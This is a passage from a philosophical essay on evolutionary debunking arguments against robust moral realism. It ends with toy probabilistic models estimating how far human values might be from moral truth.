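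Koon's more important reply concerns Eric, who learns that he has taken a drug that distorts all his judgements about what he ought to do and believe. Eric decides to give up the moral opinions he formed under its influence, then realises that the drug may also have distorted this decision. It would be absurd for him to conclude that his moral opinions are fine after all, since he now has even more reason for doubt. Koon thinks that realists are in the same position. If debunking extends to beliefs about evidence, they lose those beliefs too and do not get their moral beliefs back.

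He is right that this does nothing to restore confidence in morality, but it makes his principle harder to accept. Eric can think again once the drug wears off, but nobody can do the same with evolution's influence. A realist about both evidence and morality might have to suspend judgement on all questions about what she ought to believe, including whether she ought to suspend judgement. She could reasonably suspect that the principle that led her there was wrong.

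Antirealists about evidence, including Street, don't have this problem. According to *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), she supports her view with the example of a man who accepts that the moon's lack of water makes life there unlikely, but thinks that only amusing considerations are reasons for believing anything about life there. She denies that he has beliefs about life on the moon, and infers that people can't go badly wrong about what counts as evidence. The paper objects that he could still have a genuine but mistaken belief about *what counts as evidence*, provided that he treated evidence on that question in the normal way. If so, her example doesn't rule out a truth about evidence that is independent of his attitudes.

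The comparison with induction still favours the debunker in one respect. Even if our ancestors knew nothing about irreducible truths concerning evidence, their habit of learning from past encounters with tigers gave them true beliefs about tigers. People have made a great many successful predictions by reasoning this way. Robust realists have no comparable record for moral reasoning, because moral truths have no effects to predict.

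### Beliefs that could not easily have been false

The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane defends realism differently. As Bhogal describes the defence in *What's the Coincidence in Debunking?*, realists don't have to explain why moral beliefs match moral truths, provided the beliefs are safe and sensitive. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, and sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false.

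These conditions explain what was wrong with the belief produced by Joyce's Napoleon pill. It was not sensitive, because the woman would have believed that Napoleon lost at Waterloo even if he had won. The pill was also not a safe way to form beliefs, because someone could easily have given her a different pill.

Basic moral beliefs may do better. A true belief could have been false only if either the facts or the belief had been different. Many realists hold that basic moral truths, such as that agony is bad, are necessary and so could not have been different. If evolution could not easily have given us a different belief about agony either, our belief could not easily have been false. The belief is also sensitive, meaning that we would not have held it if it had been false, but only trivially. On the usual treatment of such conditionals, any claim about what we would have believed if something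 impossible had been the case is automatically true.

But this assumes that the belief is true. As with the robot and its sealed envelope, knowing that neither the belief nor the moral truth could have been different doesn't help us find out whether they match. The modal reply may show that evolution gives a realist who is right no reason to abandon her beliefs, but it doesn't give her evidence that she is right.

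Koon also suspects that we could easily have had different moral beliefs. He compares the evolution of moral instincts to roulette, in which a slight change in the ball's speed leads to a different number. Chimpanzees and bonobos share 99.6% of their genes, but chimpanzees are violent and male-dominated, while bonobos are far more peaceful and led by coalitions of females. The primatologist Richard Wrangham attributes the difference to gorillas, which competed with chimpanzees for food north of the Congo River but were absent from the bonobos' side. If the location of a few thousand gorillas can make this much difference, our own instincts might also have been very different.

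The evidence from apes supports Koon better on some subjects than others. The two species differ in violence and rank, but mothers in both nurse and protect their young. Beliefs about the badness of agony or the care of children may therefore be safe, if they are true, even if beliefs about fighting outsiders or obeying superiors are not. It is also unclear whether a change that took evolution a very long time to produce could "easily" have happened.

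### Coincidences with a common explanation

Bhogal thinks that a match between moral beliefs and moral truths would be suspicious even if the beliefs were safe and sensitive. He argues that robust realism makes the match a big coincidence and that we have reason to reject theories that imply big coincidences. He concludes that we have reason to reject either robust realism or the claim that our moral beliefs match the moral truths. His argument doesn't rely on the charge of circularity. He lets realists assume that their moral beliefs are true, because anyone who wants to explain a correlation may assume that it exists.

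Third-factor replies explain the match between moral beliefs and moral truth by something connected to both, but Bhogal shows that a common explanation doesn't always remove a coincidence. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin at home every day, and the two coins always land the same way. The Big Bang is a common cause of all the tosses, and if the laws of nature are deterministic, it guaranteed that the coins would match. Learning this wouldn't make the matches any less suspicious.

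To remove the coincidence, we would need to explain why the two sides match, not just explain each side in detail. The eighteenth-century doctor John Arbuthnot found that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of 82 years. Even if someone explained why each child was a boy or a girl, the pattern might still look like an accident. Biologists have a better explanation, which is that selection favours equal numbers of males and females at sexual maturity and, since more boys die young, more boys at birth.

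In Bhogal's view, third-factor replies are like the appeal to the Big Bang. They explain why a parent believes she should feed her child and why she should in fact feed him, and then offer these two explanations as an explanation of why she is right.

This is too harsh on part of Enoch's reply. If survival is good, evolution would have given our ancestors roughly true beliefs about what to pursue, whichever foods and habits happened to keep them alive. That is more like the explanation of Arbuthnot's births, because it doesn't depend on the details. But it doesn't explain why we are right about survival itself, which Enoch admits is a small miracle.

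Bhogal only sketches his answer to Clarke-Doane. He thinks that we have reason to reject a theory that leaves a striking correlation unexplained, even if the correlation could not easily have failed to hold, and that scientific practice supports this. In one of his examples, radiation from the early universe has almost the same temperature everywhere, even in regions too far apart ever to have exchanged heat. Some versions of the Big Bang theory explain each region's temperature by the initial state of the universe, but leave it a coincidence that the temperatures match. Bhogal reports that physicists treated this as a powerful reason to reject those versions. But a different initial state might have produced different temperatures, so the example doesn't show that we have reason to reject a theory when the correlation it leaves unexplained could not easily have failed to hold.

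Lutz, in *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology*, points out that an argument of this form is not really about knowledge. The objection is that a theory leaves a striking pattern unexplained, and one can answer it by denying either the theory or the pattern. Street would give up robust realism. But anyone who asks how far human values would be from moral truth *if* robust realism were true has to hold realism fixed, so for that person the argument is a reason to doubt that the two match. It counts most strongly against a close match, because being right about nearly everything would be a bigger coincidence than being right about agony and food and wrong about much else.

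### Estimating the distance

If realists may rely on moral beliefs, they can argue that human values are fairly close to moral truth. They could start from the beliefs they are surest of, perhaps that agony is bad and that everyone's welfare matters, and then work out where evolution would have led people away from them. They might conclude that most people care too much about relatives and too little about outsiders or animals, but are not hopelessly wrong. But reflective hive-bees could use the same method to conclude that their own values were fairly close. The two conclusions can't both be true if a single moral truth applies to everyone and rules out killing one's brothers for the hive. Creatures who estimate their error in this way will tend to find that it is small, however far they are from the moral truth.

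If realists may not rely on moral beliefs, they cannot use those beliefs to estimate whether human values are close to moral truth or far from it. Someone who sets her moral intuitions aside has to decide how likely each possible moral truth was before she consulted them, which is a separate problem.

Vavova's more permissive standard seems right for ordinary moral life. A doctor who is certain that torture is wrong doesn't have to suspend that belief until somebody refutes Koon. But the standard is less suitable for estimating how wrong human values might be, because it lets us assume from the start that many of them are right. Kelly's approach would give our intuitions some weight without treating them as settled, so it would probably support a greater distance between human values and moral truth than a confident realist expects. How much greater depends on how far we should trust intuitions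 that we would probably have had whether or not they were true, and neither side has shown how to determine this.

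## Parfit's reply and selective debunking

If moral intuitions deserve only partial trust, it matters which of them deserve the most. The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that natural selection did not produce all our moral beliefs, and that people hold some of these beliefs because they can see that the beliefs are true. He argued for this in the first two volumes of *On What Matters* (2011) and replied to Street and other critics in the third (2017).

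### An ability to respond to reasons

Parfit suggests that humans did well because they were good at responding to reasons, just as cheetahs did well because they were fast and giraffes because they had long necks. Someone who took fresh tracks as a reason to believe that a lion was near was more likely to survive. Once people had this general ability, they could also use it on subjects with no bearing on survival, such as advanced mathematics and, Parfit thinks, ethics. So he doesn't need the weakest part of the tracking account, the claim that moral truths helped our ancestors.

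Parfit thinks we know the most basic moral truths much as we know simple arithmetic. A child may need to see groups of apples before she can understand that 1 + 2 = 3, but once she understands it, she no longer needs to check apples. Someone may likewise have to feel severe pain to know what agony is. Parfit thinks she can then see that what agony is like gives everyone a reason to want to avoid it, whatever they care about. He imagines a man who cares about his future suffering unless it will happen on a Tuesday. According to Parfit, this man has a reason to avoid agony next Tuesday, even if no amount of information or clear thinking would make him care about it.

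Nearly everyone agrees that the man is making a mistake. But we would probably think so whether or not Parfit was right, because ancestors who ignored their injuries one day a week would have left fewer descendants.

One of Parfit's better examples is the Golden Rule, that we should treat others as we would want them to treat us. In passages that Cofnas quotes in *The Golden Rule* (2022), Parfit observes that several of the earliest civilisations arrived at the rule independently, and says that it is "clearly not the product of evolutionary forces". He says the same of the belief that everyone's well-being matters equally. He thinks that if selection did not give people these beliefs, they may well hold them because the beliefs are credible in themselves.

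### Truths that need no place in the causal world

Many people find it hard to believe in moral truths that cause nothing and are not part of nature. J. L. Mackie objected that they would have to be very strange entities, unlike anything else in the universe. Parfit replied that moral truths are not entities at all. We can show by arithmetic that there is a prime number between two and four, without finding out where that number is. He thought the question of whether numbers "really exist" was too unclear to have an answer, and that moral truths are similar.

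Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Point of View of the Universe* describes the resulting position as non-naturalistic but also "non-metaphysical and non-ontological". Philosophers often call it relaxed realism. Parfit confusingly called it a form of non-realism, but it is still robust realism, since he didn't reduce moral truths to natural facts, attribute effects to them or make them depend on attitudes.

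Relaxed realism may answer Mackie, but it doesn't answer the Darwinian dilemma. Street wrote that realism about irreducible, causally idle truths lies "squarely within the target" of her argument. She asks why our beliefs would match such truths, and the match is just as puzzling if the truths are not entities.

T. M. Scanlon offers a version that looks more promising. He thinks each subject, such as mathematics or morality, has its own standards for settling its questions. Anyone competent with moral standards should then get much of morality right. But Darwin's hive-bees would also have standards, which would require sisters to kill their brothers. If each set of standards settles what is right for those who use it, moral truth depends on which standards a creature has, and the view is no longer realist in Street's sense. If only one set is correct, we still need some reason to think it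 is ours.

Parfit cared about this partly because he thought the stakes were high. He argued that nothing would really matter if naturalism or expressivism were true, according to *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2018), a review in Philosophy in Review of a collection of essays about his work. Another review of the collection, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, contains a neat objection. If a world without value would be as bleak as Parfit feared, it is hard to see how he could improve it by adding truths that, on his account, add nothing to what exists.

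### Street's answer and the third volume

In her essay for that collection, "Nothing 'Really' Matters, but That's Not What Matters", Street accepts that nothing matters independently of everyone's attitudes but denies that this should trouble us. Things matter *to* creatures who care about them, and she thinks no other kind of mattering is needed. Suppose a mother whose son is recovering from an illness becomes convinced that his recovery has no stance-independent value. On Street's view, the mother has as much reason to be glad as before, because that reason always came from what she values.

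Street thinks her dilemma applies to any natural cause of moral beliefs, so it would not help Parfit if some of those beliefs came from a source other than natural selection.

In his third volume, Parfit replied that her argument undermines itself, since our beliefs about evidence also come from evolved faculties. Koon tried to answer this objection with the story of Eric and the drug. Parfit put more weight on his other reply, that selection could not have greatly influenced *all* our moral beliefs. He thought the belief that everyone's well-being matters equally would not have helped anyone's ancestors reproductively or socially.

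Some of Parfit's allies thought he was wrong to contest the evolutionary explanation of our moral beliefs. Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Knowing What Matters*, argued that neither the evolutionary origin of our moral psychology nor our inability to prove it more reliable than the alternatives affects whether we are justified in relying on it. In a later post, *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), he argued that Parfit had conceded too much. If moral facts cause nothing, the sceptical worry arises whatever caused our moral beliefs, so by contesting the evolutionary explanation Parfit left his view "hostage to empirical fortune". Parfit answered that we can't just assume that every possible cause of our moral beliefs would be equally bad.

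That reply is fair but incomplete. On Parfit's view, moral truths are never among the causes of our moral beliefs, so he needs some other cause that leads to true ones, and he proposes reasoning. Chappell is right that Parfit gave the biology too much importance. But a hive-bee could also decline to worry about where her moral psychology came from, so Chappell's position is little help in working out how far human values are from moral truth.

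### Universal benevolence

In "The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason" (2012), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer turned the idea behind Parfit's examples into a method. They wanted to solve a problem that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick could not. Andes (2019) explains in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology* that Sidgwick's way of consulting rational intuition seemed to support two incompatible views. One was utilitarianism, which rests on universal benevolence, the principle that each individual's good matters as much as anyone else's. The other was egoism, the view that everyone should pursue their own good. Sidgwick could find no reason to prefer one to the other.

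De Lazari-Radek and Singer use evolution to break the tie. They accept a good deal of Street's case, and Davies (2015) takes them to concede that selection pushed most of our moral beliefs in directions unconnected with the truth. But they think an intuition is as reliable as it can be if it passes three tests:

1. After careful reflection, it seems self-evident.
2. Other careful thinkers have reached it independently.
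3. There is no plausible explanation of it as the product of evolution or of some other process that does not track truth.

They argue that universal benevolence passes the third test. Ancestors who cared as much about strangers as about themselves would have left fewer descendants, so selection can't have favoured the principle directly. Egoism and partiality towards kin fail the test because we would expect selection to produce them. They conclude that Sidgwick's tie disappears and that we ought to do whatever is best for everyone.

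Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest that we can grasp the principle of universal benevolence because reason comes as a package. Selection could not have given people the reasoning they needed to survive without also giving them the capacity for higher mathematics and for seeing moral truths. *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* (2015) objects that this shows only how we *could* have acquired such insight, not that we did. If belief in universal benevolence is a by-product of a useful ability, we can explain the belief without assuming it is true.

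Egoism is also an odd target for this argument. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, points out that evolution plausibly explains why people give *priority* to their own good and that of their relatives. But egoists think that each person has reason to promote only her own good, and doing so would have been a poor strategy in the small, close-knit groups our ancestors lived in. If anything, selection explains why most people reject egoism. The argument works better against parental favouritism than against egoism, the view that troubled Sidgwick.

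### Did careful thinkers agree?

De Lazari-Radek and Singer rely on the Golden Rule to show independent agreement, finding it in Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Hindu and Buddhist writings. They admit that it doesn't require universal benevolence, but they think that it requires impartiality and that leading thinkers in all five traditions regarded it as the essence of morality.

Cofnas examined the five traditions and found that this was true only of Christianity. The command in Leviticus to love your fellow as yourself appears beside a reference to "the sons of your people", and most rabbinic commentators took "fellow" to mean a fellow Jew. The sage Hillel told a would-be convert that the whole Torah amounts to not doing to others what you hate. But a search of the classic rabbinic literature found 80 passages that rank something as equal to all the Torah or all the commandments, and the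 fifteen things ranked this way include circumcision, living in Israel and putting fringes on garments. Hindu commentators rarely discuss the rule separately. Confucius recommended a version of it, but his follower Mencius called the philosopher Mozi a beast for teaching equal care for everyone, which Mencius thought denied the special duties people owe their fathers.

Even the Christian version isn't very close to universal benevolence. Jesus told his followers to love people who abused them and give to anyone who asked. This doesn't count everyone's good equally, since it seems to leave out the followers' own. He also showed no particular concern for animals.

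Cofnas suggests that moral teachers kept arriving at the rule because asking people to imagine themselves in someone else's position makes use of their empathy, which makes them easier to live with. Thomas Nagel had considered a similar explanation and rejected it. He argued that if the question "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" worked only by arousing an unpleasant feeling, people could just as well take a tranquilliser. Cofnas answers that some people do quiet their consciences with drink and drugs, and others never feel anything, but a teaching method only has to work some of the time.

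A few thinkers taught that all human beings count equally. They included Mozi and some Anglican theologians, such as George Berkeley, who wrote several decades before Jeremy Bentham set out the principle of utility. But Mozi reasoned about the wishes of Heaven, and the Anglicans about those of a God who could reward or punish them forever. If belief in such a God spread because it helped large groups cooperate, as the psychologist Ara Norenzayan has argued, then the belief in impartiality also has a natural explanation.

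This damages the argument from agreement more than it damages the principle of universal benevolence, which may be true even if few people have ever believed it. A realist can also point out that secular philosophers have found the principle compelling. But Sidgwick himself found egoism just as compelling, and Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, considers disagreement among philosophers as part of a case for a more sceptical conclusion.

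### How far the debunking spreads

Universal benevolence requires us to count everyone's good equally, but de Lazari-Radek and Singer admit that it doesn't specify what anyone's good consists in. To get guidance from the principle, they have to add something like the claim that suffering is bad. Kahane argues that if natural selection explains any of our evaluative beliefs, it explains our belief that suffering is bad.

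Their argument against partiality even seems to presuppose that selection also favoured the familiar beliefs about well-being. A tendency to put one's own family first would have been useless to our ancestors unless they also had roughly the right idea of what to do for their families, such as feeding them and keeping them out of pain, so selection must have favoured the two together. If that history discredits a mother's belief that her son comes first, it also discredits her belief that it is bad for him to be burned.

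De Lazari-Radek and Singer say that if evolution debunks every theory of well-being, no theory gains an advantage, and we can go back to comparing them on other grounds. Kahane imagines cult members who disagree about what makes their leader so great and discover that they admire him only because someone brainwashed them. They should not conclude that they can carry on with the discussion just because all their opinions are equally unreliable.

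Some beliefs about well-being might survive debunking. Selection seems unlikely to have favoured the view that the best life consists of ascetic contemplation, celibate communion with God, or a devotion to beauty that might even involve welcoming pain. Someone who kept only beliefs of this kind could still be a utilitarian of sorts, but she would see nothing bad in suffering or good in happiness. Kahane remarks that Singer's views, which many people find repugnant, would look almost like common sense by comparison. He also thinks it would be odd if removing every evolutionary influence from ethics left us with exactly the theory that some philosophers already defended.

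People who believe in special duties to their children can use the same defenses as people who believe that suffering is bad. Reason may independently confirm that suffering is bad, as Parfit thought, but believers in special duties can say that it confirms those duties too. A third-factor reply like Skarsaune's may also be enough to defend the belief that suffering is bad, but they can build a similar reply of their own. Giving up realism would protect both beliefs.

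Another possibility is that we know by introspection that pain is bad. Kahane distinguishes being aware of a pain, and of what it is like, from being aware that it is *bad*. Evolution may explain why we take pain to be bad even if nobody doubts that we feel it. It doesn't help to reply that selection needed only to make us hate pain and that we worked out its badness for ourselves, because one could equally say that parents worked out their duties for themselves after selection made them love their children.

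Kahane is right that evolutionary history cannot separate these beliefs by itself. Selective debunking could still work if we started out much surer of some beliefs than others. Suppose a woman is 99.9% sure that agony is bad and 80% sure that parents should favour their own children, and that learning how both beliefs evolved cuts the odds of each by a factor of ten. She should then be about 99% sure about agony but only 29% sure about favouritism. This would give de Lazari-Radek and Singer most of what they want. But her greater initial confidence about agony may also be a product of evolution, so a debunker would object to her starting with those numbers.

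### Beliefs that selection did not shape

Shafer-Landau has proposed a method similar to de Lazari-Radek and Singer's. He reasons that if we can identify the moral beliefs that selection shaped by noticing which ones were advantageous, we can also identify undistorted beliefs by noticing which ones gave no advantage. Reflection could then start from the undistorted beliefs, which might include the belief that all people have equal moral value.

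McKay thinks that if selection did not shape a moral intuition, that is a reason to trust it less, not more. Accurate faculties become common in a species because selection favours them over inaccurate ones, and an intuition that selection did not shape has never gone through that process. So he argues that moral intuitions probably don't track the truth whether selection shaped them or not.

He also does not think that culture would do better. Even if someone's ancestors chose certain norms after careful thought, they had the same evolved desires as everyone else and no better access to moral truth.

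McKay's general claim is a little too strong, because people can reason well about subjects that never affected their ancestors, such as quantum physics. He accepts this but replies, much as Street did, that such reasoning began from simple beliefs that selection had kept fairly accurate, whereas moral reasoning did not.

This is a serious problem for universal benevolence. People usually reach the principle by starting from the conviction that their own good matters, noticing that nothing about them is special from an impartial point of view, and concluding that everyone's good matters equally. The move to impartiality may be excellent reasoning, but the conviction it starts from is very clearly a product of natural selection. A hive-bee who began with the conviction that the good of her hive matters could reason the same way and conclude that all hives matter equally, without giving up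 the killing of brothers.

So even if selection did not produce universal benevolence, the people who believe in it may still depend on premises that selection did produce. To avoid this, a realist has to say that we grasp the principle directly, as Parfit thought, and accept that we have no independent evidence that we can.

### One child or five strangers

If a mother in a burning building could save either her daughter or five children she has never met, but not both, most people would expect her to save her daughter. Many would think less of her if she didn't.

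Suppose this mother would save her daughter unless there were more than a hundred children in the other room. On Enoch's view she may be roughly right, because her daughter's survival and the strangers' survival are both good, and his argument doesn't determine how to weigh them. If universal benevolence is true and the children have equally good lives ahead of them, she should go to the other room whenever it contains at least two children. She is then wrong in every case from two to a hundred, and her error is largest at a hundred, when ninety-nine more children die than if she had gone to the other room.

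A utilitarian can soften this somewhat. Children do better with devoted parents, so it may be best for everyone that parents love their own children more, even though that love will lead a few of them to save their own child from a fire when they should have saved others. This argument would leave much of ordinary family life as it is, but it would not justify a system in which rich parents buy their children a small advantage with money that could have saved several others.

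Suppose that Kahane is right about how far the debunking extends, and that the mother also gives up her beliefs that burning is bad and that it is good for children to live. Universal benevolence still requires her to count all six children equally, but she no longer knows what would be good for any of them. If the good turned out to be ascetic contemplation, perhaps she should save the children who seemed most likely to take it up.

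If realists use reason in the way de Lazari-Radek and Singer propose, they come to know the moral truth by finding that it is some distance from what nearly everyone feels, although realists usually hope reason will show that human values are not so badly wrong. The method makes this result likely in advance, because an intuition passes the third test only if selection would not have been expected to produce it, and a principle close to ordinary human values will usually fail. The principles that pass may still be true, but their strangeness is partly a result of how we chose them, so it isn't independent evidence that moral truth is strange.

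The realist has some consolation. If people can recognise the truth of universal benevolence by thinking carefully, moral truth may be far from what they now want but fairly close to what they would endorse on reflection. They may still be unable to live by a principle they endorse, though. Parfit accepted that moral truths need not motivate everyone they apply to. After years of thought, the mother might sincerely agree that she ought to save the five and still be unable to leave her daughter.

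## From unreliable beliefs to an expected distance

If universal benevolence is true, the mother in the burning building has only one mistaken belief, about how much more her own child matters, but it would lead her to choose wrongly in 99 different fires. How far she is from moral truth therefore depends on whether we count mistaken beliefs or wrong choices.

### Error counts, rankings and lost value

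The simplest measure is the error count, the number of moral questions people answer wrongly. It depends a lot on how we divide morality into questions. Someone who thinks animal suffering doesn't matter gets one question wrong if we ask about animals in general, and thousands wrong if we ask about each species.

Ranking distance is the share of pairs of possible outcomes that people would rank in the opposite order to the true one. Value loss is how much worse things go when people act on their own values than when they do what is truly best.

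Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill provide a scale for measuring value loss in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. Human extinction scores 0, and the best future that humanity could feasibly reach scores 1. A future scores 0.4, for example, if having it for certain would be exactly as good as a gamble with a 40% chance of the best future and a 60% chance of extinction.

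People can do well when measured by how many pairs of outcomes they rank correctly but badly when measured by the outcome they choose, or the reverse. Suppose they rank ten outcomes, which make 45 pairs, and choose the one they rank first. If they put the truly worst outcome first and order the other nine correctly, they get only 9 pairs wrong but choose the worst outcome. If they put the truly best outcome first and reverse the order of the other nine, they get 36 pairs wrong but still choose the best outcome.

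Value loss also grows with power. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill compare people who think that well-being is pleasure with people who think it is getting what one wants. At present both groups would cure the same diseases, because health helps with almost everything. But if they could redesign minds, the first group might create beings in a state of uniform bliss with hardly any desires, and the second would regard most of this as a waste. One of the groups is already wrong today, but its mistake leads to a large loss of value only when people have the power to make such drastic changes.

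### What remains after debunking

Debunkers say that evolution would have given people much the same values whatever the moral truth was. We can state what follows from this with Bayes' theorem. Let *T* be some candidate for the moral truth, and let *H* be the fact that humans have the values they have. Then

*P*(*T* given *H*) = *P*(*T*) × *P*(*H* given *T*) / *P*(*H*).

If humans would have been equally likely to end up with their present values whichever candidate was true, then *P*(*H* given *T*) equals *P*(*H*), the two cancel, and the probability of *T* stays at its prior, the probability it had before we considered human values. We then find the expected distance by multiplying each candidate's distance from human values by its prior and adding up the results.

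A successful debunking argument removes our evidence that moral truth is close to human values, but it gives us no evidence that moral truth is far away. Similarly, if a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, its reading is no evidence of the temperature. In a living room, the true temperature is probably still within a few degrees of 20, while on an unexplored planet it could be almost anything. Debunkers have argued that our moral beliefs are unreliable in this way. To conclude that human values are far from moral truth, they also have to show that moral truth could be almost anything, like the temperature on the unexplored planet.

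A belief can also be false but close to the truth, as Newton's physics was. When a reader made this point in a comment on Chappell's post *moral lottery* (2011), Chappell replied that Street's argument, if it works, casts doubt even on whether we are anywhere near the truth. That seems right about our evidence, but we could be near the truth without having evidence that we are.

### The normative lottery

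Street does have an argument about the prior. In a passage that Chappell quotes, she compares the realist to a woman whose only reason for insisting that she won the New York Lottery is that she entered it. There are countless coherent systems of values, including those of an ideally consistent Caligula and of someone who thinks nothing matters more than counting blades of grass. Realists think that one such system, or perhaps a few, is correct. Given the odds, Street says, they should conclude that their own is probably not.

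Chappell replies that the argument works only if every system of values has roughly the same chance of being true. We give lottery tickets equal odds because we know how the draw works, but no random draw determined the moral truth. He thinks pain is overwhelmingly more likely to be bad in itself than good in itself, and he finds no reason in Street's argument to think otherwise.

He is right that nobody drew the moral truth at random. If someone had drawn it from a hat containing a trillion slips, each with a different way of scoring outcomes, it would be absurd to feel confident that the slip matched human values. But it doesn't follow that we can choose any odds we like. Nobody drew the billionth digit of pi either, and a person who hasn't looked it up should still give each possible digit a probability of one in ten. That is easy because there are exactly ten digits, but nobody has a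 similar list of possible moral truths.

### Three candidate priors

If we spread probability evenly over all the possibilities, the result depends on how we list them. With two options, that pain is good or that it is bad, each gets a half. Adding the option that pain is neutral gives each a third. If we also list separately every kind of creature whose pain might be the only kind that matters, the view that all pain is bad becomes one possibility among millions. We can't give every item on an infinite list the same positive probability, because the total would exceed one.

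Spreading probability evenly over rankings of outcomes also means giving each ranking the same probability as its reverse. Someone who did this would have to say that saving a drowning child is as likely to make the world worse as to make it better. This doesn't prove that the prior is wrong, but no debunker seems to act on it.

Simplicity is a more promising guide, since it works well in science. One way to apply it is to halve a theory's probability for each extra binary digit needed to state it, so a theory ten digits longer than its rival starts out about a thousand times less likely. Street remarks that human values look like a "disparate mishmash", some concerning ourselves, others our families, and others strangers and animals. If moral truth is simple, it is probably much tidier than human values.

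Preferring simpler moral truths doesn't favour the ones that resemble our values. "Pain is good" is as short as "pain is bad". "There should be as much helium as possible" may be shorter than either once we spell everything out, because a helium atom is easier to describe than a creature that can suffer. A realist might answer that consciousness is a basic feature of the world and needs no long description. She may be right, but then the simplicity of claims about pain depends largely on her choosing a language that treats consciousness as basic.

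The remaining option is to let intuition set the prior, as Chappell does. An obvious objection is that a prior is supposed to come before the evidence. Our certainty that pain is bad seems to come from an intuition, and the debunker has just argued that we would have this intuition whether or not pain was bad. Calling the certainty a prior looks like a way to keep relying on the intuition despite that argument.

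Chappell replies that luck casts doubt on a way of thinking if it reached the truth by luck, but not if we were merely lucky to acquire a reliable one. A woman who narrowly escaped growing up in a cult was lucky to learn to think reliably, and she needn't trust her reasoning any less because of it. He suggests that certain psychologies "fit" the moral facts, and that people who have such a psychology are justified in what they conclude. If we learn that we could easily have had a different one, he thinks we should be relieved.

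This may be enough to defend moral knowledge, if we have it. It is less useful for estimating distance, because we would need to know how likely it is that our psychology fits. Chappell accepts that aliens could have a coherent morality in which sadistic torture is the greatest good, but such aliens could express the same relief in the same words.

He also points out that if Street says we are *required* to give all moral systems equal odds, whatever our own attitudes to evidence, she has assumed a truth of the kind she denies. This is a good objection to using the lottery against realism. It doesn't apply to the question of how far away moral truth would be *if* robust realism were true, because anyone who asks that has already allowed such truths. On that assumption there may well be a correct prior, but there is no obvious way to find out what it is.

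### Twenty questions

Without a convincing prior, we can only give some weight to several hypotheses and see how the estimate changes. The following model illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose morality consists of 20 equally important yes-or-no questions, and humanity has one answer to each.

If evolution had no relation to moral truth, and each answer is as likely to be wrong as right, we should expect 10 errors. Now suppose that a third-factor reply like Enoch's succeeds for 12 questions about survival and welfare, so that people have only a 10% chance of being wrong about each, while on the other 8 they do no better than chance. The expected number of errors is then

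12 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5.2.

Finally, suppose that selective debunking is correct, that it rejects 7 answers as products of evolution, and that the other 13 are true. Then there are 7 errors.

These have to be rival hypotheses because they can't be combined. Kahane, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, argues that using debunking to decide between moral views is incompatible with Joyce and Street's more sweeping argument. Someone who thinks evolution has discredited all 20 answers can't also keep 13 of them.

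If we give the three hypotheses credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the expected number of errors is

0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 5.2 + 0.2 × 7 = 7.48,

or a little over a third of the questions.

But moral questions often have more than two possible answers. Instead of asking whether parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, we could ask how much more, and offer ten options. Someone who answers at random is then wrong nine times out of ten.

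| Hypothesis | Credence | Expected errors, two options | Expected errors, ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relation | 0.4 | 10 | 18 |
| Third factor | 0.4 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| Selective debunking | 0.2 | 7 | 7 |
| Weighted average | | 7.48 | 11.96 |

The estimate has risen from 37% of the questions to 60%, although we have learned nothing about evolution or morality. This change affects the estimate more than which philosophers we believe does. If we rejected third-factor replies completely and moved their credence to the hypothesis of no relation, the yes-or-no estimate would rise only to 9.4.

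Street's paper uses both ways of counting. She lists six common judgements and reverses each, which gives two options per question, so random answers would be right half the time. That would be bad, but it would not justify her conclusion that our judgements are in all likelihood mostly off track. She bases that conclusion on the vast number of judgements that are logically possible.

Finer options also make each error smaller, which an error count ignores. Suppose that the options form a scale, and that both the human answer and the true one are equally likely to be anywhere on it. With two options the average gap between them is half the length of the scale. With ten it is about 37%, so people are wrong more often but by less. (This helps only where the options do form a scale. Happiness and helium don't.)

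Very different distributions of errors can also have the same average. If the 20 yes-or-no answers are right or wrong independently, each with an even chance, the probability of five errors or fewer is about 2%. If instead all 20 are right when a single premise is true and wrong when it is false, and the premise has an even chance of being true, then there are either no errors or 20, with equal probability. The expected number is 10 in both cases. Third-factor replies make many moral beliefs depend on one premise, so someone who accepts such a reply but doubts its premise should think that human values may be very close to moral truth or very far from it, and that the expected distance is one of the less likely results.

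### How small errors can lose most of the value

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety, and not their sum. A world full of happy, free clones would do badly on variety, and that might spoil most of what was good about the rest. If there are five factors and humanity achieves 80% on each, the result is

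0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

Two thirds of the value is lost, although no single factor looks disastrous. If value were the average of the factors, humanity would have achieved 80% of it.

Forethought illustrates the point with a toy model in which a future's score is the product of five factors, each taking a random value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, while one at the 75th percentile scores 0.034.

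The same can happen in the model with 20 questions. Suppose each wrong answer cuts the remaining value of the future by a fifth, and errors on the uncertain questions are independent. With yes-or-no questions and the same credences as before, people would answer 63% of the questions correctly but achieve only about 23% of the possible value. If each error instead removed one twentieth of the total value, they would achieve 63% of it.

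It is hard to say how seriously to take this. Multiplication seems right for some combinations of goods, since someone with severe depression may get little from an otherwise enviable life. But a person with four of the five things that make life good usually has much more than nothing. Whether goods multiply or add is also a moral question, and we would answer it with the same intuitions whose reliability is in doubt.

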